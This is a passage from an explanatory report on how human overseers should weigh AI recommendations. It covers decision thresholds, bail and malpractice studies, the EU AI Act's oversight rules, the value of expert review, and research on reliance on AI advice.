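| 10C for wrongly deferring | 1.7% | 700C | 8.3% | 412C |
| 60C for wrongly deferring | 0.9% | 1,000C | 1.6% | 412C |

The thresholds apply to changes that the AI recommends releasing, and the expenses exclude the penalties. Punishing needless overrides harms the payments team, whose overseer often has good reason to disagree with the AI. It doesn't affect the internal tool, because that overseer already agrees with the AI about every change. Punishing wrong deferral harms the internal tool first, because a penalty of 10C is large compared with a loss of 2C. On the payments system, only a penalty above 50C changes the overseer's decisions, and the overseer then holds every change and gets no benefit from the AI.

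Punishing both mistakes equally doesn't solve the problem. With both penalties in force the threshold is (C + k)/(L + k + m), and equal penalties pull it towards 50% as they grow. To leave the threshold at C/L, the penalties must satisfy

m = k(L − C)/C.

For the payments overseer, the penalty for releasing a faulty change would have to be 49 times the penalty for holding a sound one, or 245C compared with 5C. Few managers would set penalties this way. It is easier to judge overseers by whether they applied the agreed threshold to the probability they had at the time, rather than by how the change turned out.

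### How recommendations changed judges' decisions

Kentucky's bail system provides some of the best evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, they saw whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again, based on a score from 0 to 24. In June, a new law left this risk information unchanged but added a recommendation against money bail for everyone who scored 13 or less, which covered the low- and moderate-risk groups.

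Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off. If judges had treated the recommendation only as information about risk, it should have made no difference. Albright now estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 50%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation would shift some of the blame for a visible mistake from the judge to the legislature that set the cut-off. The study does not measure blame directly, and judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Either way, the recommendation had an effect separate from that of the prediction.

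That effect may have offset an existing distortion. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that only lenient mistakes are visible. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Judges therefore face a penalty for wrongly releasing a defendant and almost none for wrongly jailing one, which lowers the level of risk at which they choose detention. Just before the law changed, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, although these groups made up 90% of cases.

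Public pressure can push judges the other way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants in bail decisions just before an election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, also found that judges used risk scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures.

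### Liability when doctors disagree with AI

American negligence law has a version of the cost-loss rule. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Under that test, AI advice should matter only as evidence about the probability. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the advice matters a good deal to them, although the experiments can't show how much of the effect is justified.

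Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

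Some of that difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning from a good AI has ignored evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the AI's error rates, and giving participants those rates changed their verdicts. One group learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Only a third of this group sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, so overseers who expect to answer for their decisions have a personal reason to record this rate. For adviser A, it is 6.4%, the share of its "release" recommendations that turn out to be faulty.

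The gap in verdicts could change when radiologists order further tests. If a radiologist's private loss from a missed bleed is proportional to the chance of losing the lawsuit, that loss is about one and a half times as large after the AI flags a scan as after it clears one. The radiologist's threshold for ordering further tests is then about a third lower after a flag. A careful radiologist has already raised the probability of a bleed because of the flag, so also lowering the threshold counts the AI's advice twice. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, thinks this leads to unnecessary tests, anxiety and higher healthcare costs for patients.

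How hospitals organise the work also affects liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same research group, in which 282 participants considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

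All these cases involved a missed abnormality, so the experiments show how jurors punish inaction but provide little evidence about how they punish needless precautions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines a decision in which neither option was clearly the precaution. A doctor gave a cancer patient either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, following or rejecting an AI's advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

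Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, since courts tend to favour standard care. The average ratings from 1,202 US adults don't support this:

| Dose given | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whether the doctor gave a standard or a non-standard dose. German adults gave significant credit for the AI's support only when the dose was standard, while the 248 German physicians did so only when it was non-standard. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to juries.

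In all three groups, participants rated rejecting a standard AI recommendation worse than accepting it. When the recommendation was non-standard, Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices statistically equivalent, but their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. The study also used a single story and collected answers in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge today's AI systems or other kinds of decision.

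Doctors see risks both in following an AI recommendation and in departing from it. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist thought that a colleague who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others worried about the legal risk of departing from a system's recommendation.

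The evidence on whether AI shields people from blame is mixed. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* tested biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, but a human adviser had about the same effect. Other survey experiments described a judge who released a drunk driver, who then killed someone. People blamed the judge about as much for following an algorithm as for overruling it. Overseers may therefore be wrong about the blame they would face, but their thresholds depend on the blame they expect.

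### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
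- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

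Article 14 does not set a threshold or require a system to give probabilities. There is a good argument that overseers can't interpret a yes/no recommendation correctly without knowing its cut-off, but this isn't in the text. The power to override is also weaker than it looks if using it can bring a penalty. The payments overseer who faces a penalty of 5C has every power Article 14 lists and still releases 250 changes that should be held.

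Regulators will also find compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that regulators still lack a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. A written threshold would give inspectors something definite to compare decisions with.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems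 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Who should set the threshold

The case for letting overseers set the threshold is that they know things a general rule leaves out. An engineer may know that a payments change affects only a few test accounts, so a fault would cost far less than 50C, which justifies a higher threshold for that change. If the engineer knows instead that the programmer was careless, they should raise p, the probability of a fault, and leave the threshold alone. The case against is that overseers bring private costs to the decision, and that different overseers may treat people with the same risk differently.

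An institution can set one threshold for all its overseers and take responsibility for it. If the company has set a 2% threshold in writing, nobody can fairly blame an overseer for holding a change that had a 10% risk of being faulty but turns out to be sound. But institutions also have private costs. Suppose a faulty payments change costs the company 50C and its customers another 50C. A company that counted only its own losses would use a threshold of 2% and think A's advice was saving money, even though the advice is worth nothing at the 1% threshold it would use if it counted both.

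The people affected by a decision often bear costs that everyone else leaves out. McKay describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. When a decision mainly affects one person, such as a patient considering a biopsy, that person has the best claim to set the threshold. But bail also affects possible victims, who would probably choose a lower threshold for detention than the defendant would. Each decision can have only one threshold, so somebody has to weigh these interests against each other.

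For decisions by public officials, a legislature or another body that answers to the public should set the threshold. Kentucky's legislators chose the cut-off for lenient bail, partly to reduce the cost of the state's jails. Such control can also lead to harsher decisions. McKay notes that changes to algorithmic recommendations increased immigration detention.

A company should usually set the threshold for its overseers, after counting the losses that fall on outsiders. Overseers should be free to depart from it when they can explain why the costs differ in a particular case. The developer has the weakest claim to set the threshold, because it normally knows neither the overseer's costs nor those of the people affected. But the developer's threshold takes effect when an AI supplies only a recommendation and nobody asks how the threshold was chosen.

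## Deciding when a closer look is worth its cost

An overseer who has the AI's probability and a threshold can act at once or first pay an engineer to look more closely at the change. The review is worth paying for only if its result could move the probability across the threshold. Otherwise the overseer would take the same action without it, and the review saves nothing.

### How strong the evidence must be

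The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a change is faulty divided by the probability that it is sound. A 10% chance of a fault is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the change is faulty divided by the probability of seeing it if the change is sound.

The payments overseer's threshold is a 2% chance of a fault, or odds of 1 to 49. A change with a 1% chance of being faulty has odds of 1 to 99, so the overseer should release it unless the evidence is at least about 2 times (99/49) as likely if the change is faulty as if it is sound. A change with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the overseer should hold it unless the evidence is at least about 5.4 times (49/9) as likely if the change is sound as if it is faulty. The internal-tool overseer's threshold is 50%, or odds of 1 to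 1, so this overseer should release the same 10% change unless the evidence is at least 9 times as likely if the change is faulty.

The same finding can change one decision and leave another unchanged. Suppose an engineer discovers that the programmer skipped a test on two changes, one to the payment system and one to the internal tool, and that skipped tests are three times as common among faulty changes as among sound ones. The probability that the payment change is faulty rises from 1% to 2.9%, and the overseer should now hold it. For the internal tool, the probability rises from 10% to 25%, but the overseer should still release the change.

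Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that inferred treatment thresholds from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases, then calculated when a rapid genetic test could change the decision. For stable hospital patients with HIV and suspected tuberculosis, the test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who could die if left untreated, the range was 0.08% to 23%. At a probability of 50%, a doctor should therefore test a stable patient but treat an unstable one immediately.

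### What a review is worth

Suppose the engineer's review catches 90% of faulty changes and clears 90% of sound ones. The engineer is then nine times as likely to warn about a faulty change as about a sound one, and nine times as likely to clear a sound change as a faulty one.

Without a review, the overseer would hold a payments change that has a 10% chance of being faulty, at a cost of C. The engineer gives a warning for 18% of such changes, and half of the changes with warnings are faulty. Holding these costs an average of 0.18C per change reviewed. The overseer releases the rest, but 1% of all the changes reviewed are faulty and wrongly cleared, which adds 0.01 × 50C = 0.5C. The average cost with a review is 0.68C, so the review is worth 0.32C.

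The same calculation for all of adviser A's groups gives:

| AI's probability | Payments: evidence needed to switch | Payments: value of a review | Internal tool: evidence needed to switch | Internal tool: value of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0 times likelier if faulty | 0.34C | 99 times likelier if faulty | 0 |
| 10% | 5.4 times likelier if sound | 0.32C | 9 times likelier if faulty | 0 |
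| 30% | 21 times likelier if sound | 0 | 2.3 times likelier if faulty | 0.20C |
| 78% | 174 times likelier if sound | 0 | 3.5 times likelier if sound | 0.12C |

A review by the same engineer is useful to the payments overseer only for changes at 1% and 10%, and to the internal-tool overseer only for changes at 30% and 78%. For a change at 10% on the internal tool, a warning raises the probability to exactly 50%, where holding and releasing have the same expected cost, so the review is still worth nothing.

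The price of the review narrows the range further. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both ends. Let d be the share of faulty changes that the review catches, e the share of sound changes that it clears, and R its price. With F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss, as before, a review is worth its price when the AI's probability lies between

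[(1 − e)F + R] / [(1 − e)F + dM] and [eF − R] / [eF + (1 − d)M].

If a review costs 0.1C, the range is 0.45% to 13.8% for the payments overseer and 20% to 80% for the internal-tool overseer. The payments overseer should review 850 of the 1,000 changes, which lowers the total expense from 700C to 500C, including 85C for the reviews. The internal-tool overseer should review 150, which saves only 11C out of 172C.

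Two reviews can be worth having when one is not. Suppose a payments change has a 30% chance of being faulty and the threshold for release is 2%. A single clearance is 9 times more likely if the change is sound than if it is faulty, but the overseer needs a ratio of 21 to get below the threshold. Two independent clearances give a ratio of 81, which is enough. If the overseer orders a second review only when the first clears the change, and releases it only when both do, the average cost falls from C to 0.58C, excluding the reviews. The reviews add 0.17C on average, because a third of the changes never reach the second one. Böttcher and Felder also assume that tests err independently, and they warn that real results may be correlated. If two engineers overlook the same kinds of fault, the ratio for their combined clearances would be much lower than 81.

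### The value of consulting a human equals expected boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, give a general rule for what a human's knowledge is worth. The rule compares the action that is best on the AI's probability alone with the action that is best after the human has contributed. The boundary regret is how much worse the first action is, judged by the updated probability. It is zero unless the human's contribution moves the probability across the threshold.

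Let p be the AI's probability and pₕ the probability after the human reports h. Write K(a, p) for the expected cost of action a, and let a* be the best action at p. The boundary regret after h is

K(a*, pₕ) − min K(a, pₕ),

where the minimum is over the available actions. The value of consulting the human is the expected cost without the report minus the average expected cost with it:

value = K(a*, p) − E[min K(a, pₕ)],

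where E means the average over the possible reports. The proof takes two steps. The updated probabilities must average back to p, because otherwise the overseer could predict which way the report would move the probability and should already have moved it. The cost of any fixed action is also a straight line in the probability (C for holding, pL for releasing), so its average over the reports is its cost at p. K(a*, p) therefore equals E[K(a*, pₕ)], and substituting this gives

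value = E[K(a*, pₕ) − min K(a, pₕ)],

which is the expected boundary regret.

For the payments change with a 10% chance of a fault, this calculation gives the same answer as before. The engineer clears such changes 82% of the time, which lowers the chance of a fault to 1.2%. Releasing then has an expected cost of 0.61C, so holding would cost 0.39C more than releasing. If the engineer gives a warning instead, holding is still the best action and there is no regret. The expected regret is therefore 0.82 × 0.39C = 0.32C.

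Shah and colleagues prove the identity for any finite number of actions and outcomes, and a computer has checked the proof. They describe the identity as a form of a classical result about the value of information. They add a way to estimate that value for each case and each reader.

The estimate depends on accurate probabilities. In simulations, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the odds in one of the two probabilities by about 2.7. In the worst combinations, the method assigned a positive value to about half of the cases in which the human's information had no value. An overseer should therefore check calibration near the threshold before using boundary regret to allocate reviews.

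### Radiologists who know more but change nothing

Shah and colleagues tested the difference between expertise and decision value on 500 chest X-rays. They paired an image classifier with 5 radiologists on 5 conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, which gave 25 reader-task pairs. For each pair they measured how much the radiologist's reading improved the prediction for each image, and correlated this with the image's boundary regret. They repeated the calculation for three thresholds without altering the classifier or the readings:

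| Threshold for acting | Average correlation between expertise and decision value | Pairs in which any reading had decision value | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. At a threshold of 5/6, almost none of these disagreements would have changed the action, because few of the classifier's probabilities were close enough to 5/6 for the radiologist's reading to move them across it. Many people would still send these images for review.

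The contrast between 1/2 and 5/6 is more reliable than the exact figures. The −0.11 comes from only seven pairs. When Shah and colleagues extended the analysis to six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists, the correlations were +0.47, +0.20 and −0.06, so the middle one changed sign. They also treated the majority view of other radiologists as the truth, so the "expertise" is partly an ability to predict what colleagues would say.

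### Choosing what to review when reviewers are scarce

An organisation with few reviewers should assign them to the cases with the highest expected boundary regret. Shah and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on the same images. Each rule selected images without using the radiologist's reading. The table gives the average gain per image from reviewing 20% of the images. A correct answer earns 1, except that correctly finding disease earns 5 at the threshold of 1/6.

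| How to choose images for review | Gain at threshold 1/2 | Gain at threshold 1/6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| Classifier most uncertain | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Radiologist expected to add most information | 0.092 | 0.129 |
| At random | 0.076 | 0.109 |

At a threshold of 5/6, no practical rule gained more than 0.004 with any budget, so the radiologists probably had better uses for their time.

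Choosing the images closest to the threshold achieved 88% of the best rule's gain when the threshold was 1/2, and nearly all of it when the threshold was 1/6. This simpler rule is a sensible starting point for most overseers because it doesn't require a model of what the reviewer is likely to find. Sending reviewers the cases they know most about did much worse, because it ignores whether their knowledge would change the decision.

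The rule has to use the right overseer's threshold. Shah and colleagues also ranked the images using a threshold of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/6. With review budgets of up to 20%, the two rankings selected no images in common. At 20%, using the wrong ranking lost about a third of the gain from review. At 50%, it did worse than choosing images at random. A company would make this mistake with the payments changes if it put both software teams' changes in one review queue, sorted by how close each change's forecast was to 50%.

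### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied the option of not deciding since at least C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose every error costs 1 and passing a case to someone else costs c. A classifier that acts on its most likely answer, which has probability p_max, pays 1 − p_max on average. It should therefore reject the case when

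p_max ≤ 1 − c,

which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should act only when it is more than 80% sure.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it with confidence scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes separate thresholds for each class as a partial remedy.

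The rule also ignores how good the human is. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer to address this by also taking account of the human's errors. Later researchers, starting with Mozannar and Sontag, developed training methods that, given enough data, lead to the best division of cases between human and machine.

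Most of that work counts all errors equally and assumes that experts can take any number of cases. Alves and colleagues let error costs differ and limit each expert's workload. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and what information to buy for that expert. A source is worth buying only when it is expected to reduce that expert's losses by more than its fee, so the best expert may depend on which sources are available.

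### Different thresholds for "safe" and "danger"

A review rule can account for unequal costs without retraining. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a classifier that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. Their main scenario uses illustrative costs of 100 units for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

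A wrong "safe" call costs 100, so acting on one with a chance r of being wrong costs 100r on average. A perfect reviewer costs 1, so review is cheaper when r is above 1%. A wrong "danger" call costs only 3, so reviewing it is cheaper when its chance of being wrong is above 1/3. Chow's rule has a single threshold, so it can't set a different one for each type of call.

Yu and colleagues then tried to improve the estimate of r. They trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day was. It ranked days by risk of error slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it did not lower the cost on the 1,208 test days:

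| Policy, with a perfect reviewer | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with a 50% cut-off | None | About 2.6 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |
| Classifier with a cost-based cut-off | None | 0.596 |
| Second model's estimate of error risk | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

For "safe" calls, the decision depends on whether the risk of error is above or below 1%, and the second model had only about 100 errors to learn from. It could rank days by risk in roughly the right order and still be wrong about which were below 1%.

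Most of the saving came from replacing the 50% cut-off with one based on the costs, which requires no reviewers. An overseer should probably make this change before paying for a more elaborate review system.

Chow's rule won't always do better. Across 12 other classifiers, its cost was lower than the second model's for six and higher for six. It did badly with a classifier that Yu and colleagues deliberately made overconfident, with a cost of 1.478 a day compared with 0.566. Simply recalibrating the confidence separately for "safe" and "danger" calls did about as well on average as the six signals.

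### How accurate the reviewer must be

Reviewers make mistakes, so if the reviewer's answer is final, sending cases to review raises overall accuracy only when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on those cases. Yu and colleagues calculated a break-even accuracy of 93.05% for the days that their second model sent to review. Without review, the classifier was right on 92.7% of all days. In their simulations, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered this to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

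The break-even for cost can be very different. Let a be the reviewer's accuracy and p the probability of danger. Yu and colleagues put the full cost of a review at

1 + (1 − a)[100p + 3(1 − p)],

which is the fee plus the average cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold for reviewing "safe" calls hardly moves, from 1% to 1.2%. But no "danger" call is worth reviewing any more. Even when the classifier is only just above 50%, acting on the warning costs 1.5, while a review costs about 3.6, because the reviewer might wrongly dismiss a real danger. The reviewer would have to be right more than 99% of the time before reviewing any "danger" call made sense.

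These break-evens apply when the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's. An overseer who combines the two answers can benefit from a less accurate reviewer. For a payments change at 1%, a free review has some value if the engineer is right more than 67% of the time about both faulty and sound changes. The required accuracy rises to 84% for a change at 10% and 95% for one at 30%. Above these levels, the engineer's report is strong enough to move the probability across the threshold.

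### When the AI is outside its experience

Yu and colleagues also applied the Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations without retraining it. Its error rate rose to between 34% and 83%. Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review, because the classifier still assigned high confidence to its wrong predictions. The rule was never the policy with the lowest cost.

A separate check compared each day's measurements with the training data and, if they differed too much, assumed that the classifier had at least a 50% risk of error. It flagged every day at every station, so the system sent them all for review, at a cost of 1 per day. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only because the simulated reviewer made no errors and could handle every day. When reviewers could see only a fixed share of days, the check did not help to choose them, because it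 detected that the measurements were unlike the training data but not which of the classifier's calls were wrong.

A payments overseer whose AI starts receiving an unfamiliar kind of software change is in a similar position, and should review or hold those changes until the AI has a record on them, which the reviews help to build. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies reviewers with a limited queue, in a setting where nobody learns whether an answer was correct if it is accepted without review. A review can therefore be worth more than it saves on the case being reviewed.

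### Measuring what people and AI add to each other

Before requesting reviews, an overseer would like to know whether the engineers have any information that the AI lacks. Finding out requires a record of both judgments on the same cases, because separate accuracy records don't show whether the two rely on the same evidence. Suppose the AI and an engineer each put the risk from a change at 30%, both are well calibrated, and the base rate is 10%. The probability is still 30% if they are relying on the same evidence, but it is 62% if their evidence is independent, and then the internal-tool overseer should hold the change instead of releasing it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the general point that calibration alone doesn't reveal when to rely on one agent or the other. People may assume independence, as radiologists did in an experiment reported in *Combining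 Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure complementary information from such a joint record. To find what an AI could add to human decisions, they train one model to predict the outcome from the human decisions alone and another to predict it from the human decisions and the AI's predictions together. They then choose the best action under each model and compare the average payoffs:

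complementary value = payoff using both − payoff using the human decisions alone.

Swapping the roles of human and AI gives the value the human could add to the AI. If the payoff reflects the overseer's own costs, this value is the average boundary regret across all cases, so it is the most the overseer could gain by consulting the human every time.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features of the houses that participants saw only under meaningless labels, so it could add more information to their guesses. By this measure, this AI could reduce the error of the human guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other.

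The difference in practice was much smaller. People's errors fell by 6.2 points with the more complementary AI and by 6.0 with the other. The gap widened when the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI added information, with errors falling by 6.9 and 5.3 points respectively. Guo and colleagues built the difference between the AIs into the experiment, so the results show that the measure can detect complementary information, but not how much of it exists in ordinary work.

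Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests rather than other radiologists' opinions as the ground truth. Each of the five AI models added information to the radiologists' reports, and vice versa. However, they used a payoff based on the Brier score, which averages over all thresholds. A hospital with a particular threshold would need to repeat the calculation with its own payoffs, because the added information might never change its decisions.

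### Advice that discourages people from looking

AI advice can also reduce how much people find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives an example in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who might have one of three conditions:

| Condition | Probability | Benefit of treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk illness | 30% | 1 |
| Condition that treatment makes worse | 60% | −3 |
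| Severe illness | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, which takes effort valued at 0.244 and leads to decisions worth an average of 0.364 per patient. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients. For the others, treatment would do harm on average and investigating no longer seems worth the effort, so the doctor leaves them all untreated. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because patients with the low-risk illness miss out on a treatment that would have helped them.

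The doctor is still better off, with a net benefit of 0.300 instead of 0.120, and is behaving rationally. The patients are harmed because the doctor bears the cost of investigating while they bear the consequences of the decision. Whenever advice can cause this kind of harm, making it steadily more informative can first worsen the decisions and then improve them. Making the advice easier to interpret can also worsen the decisions.

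*Does AI Help or Harm?* proves that this harm cannot occur when there are only two possible states, such as "faulty" and "sound". Advice can then only raise or lower the probability of each state, and can't shift attention from one distinction to another. The proof assumes that people can gather as much or as little information as they like, and that the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the information removes.

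A single review at a fixed cost doesn't meet that condition, so advice can do harm even with two states. Suppose half of the internal tool's changes were faulty, and the overseer personally bore the 0.1C cost of each review. Without AI, the overseer would review everything, and delays and faults would cost the company 600C per 1,000 changes. Now suppose an AI sorts the changes into two equal groups, with fault rates of 19% and 81%. A review is worth its cost only between 20% and 80%, so the overseer stops reviewing. That saves the overseer 100C of effort but raises the company's cost to 690C. If the company counted the overseer's effort as its own expense, the total would fall from 700C to 690C.

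In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident. A company that keeps people on such cases as a safeguard should check whether they still investigate, because a person who approves the AI's answer without looking adds no information that could move the probability across the threshold.

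## How people in fact follow and override AI advice

The threshold rule describes what an overseer should do with advice. People depart from it by ignoring good advice, accepting bad advice, and counting the same evidence twice. Each mistake needs a different remedy.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people helped by the AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI alone.

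The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one set of tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They were right about 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

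Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the exercise on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. They found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

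Studies that count correct answers treat following bad advice and rejecting good advice as equally serious errors. In such a study, the payments overseer, who rightly holds many changes that turn out to be sound, would appear to be refusing good advice.

### Deferring too often, or at the wrong times

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this definition leads to contradictions. If people assisted by an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting wrong recommendations, a sign that they rely on it too much.

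Their own definition covers only cases in which the person had reached a different answer from the AI before seeing its advice. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information.

For the internal tool, a needless hold and a released fault each cost C more than the right action, so counting correct decisions is enough. Suppose an engineer and the AI disagree about 100 changes, 50 routine and 50 unusual. The AI is right about 80% of the routine changes and 30% of the unusual ones.

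| Decision maker | Routine changes: follows AI | Unusual changes: follows AI | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the AI | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Ideal | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Ideal, but made to follow the AI 70 times | 50 | 20 | 67 |
| Actual engineer | 35 | 35 | 52 |

Always following the AI is the baseline here, because it beats always following the engineer. The ideal decision maker gets 20 more decisions right than that. Guo and colleagues express the engineer's losses as shares of this possible gain:

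- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is (75 − 67)/20 = 40%.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. It is (67 − 52)/20 = 75%.

The losses add up to more than 100% because the engineer does worse than the baseline.

A manager who noticed that the engineer follows the AI 70 times, when the ideal is 50, might tell the engineer to trust it less. But if the engineer cut back to 50 without learning to tell the two kinds of change apart, they would follow the AI on 25 of each kind and get only 50 right. Until they can tell the difference, they should follow the AI every time.

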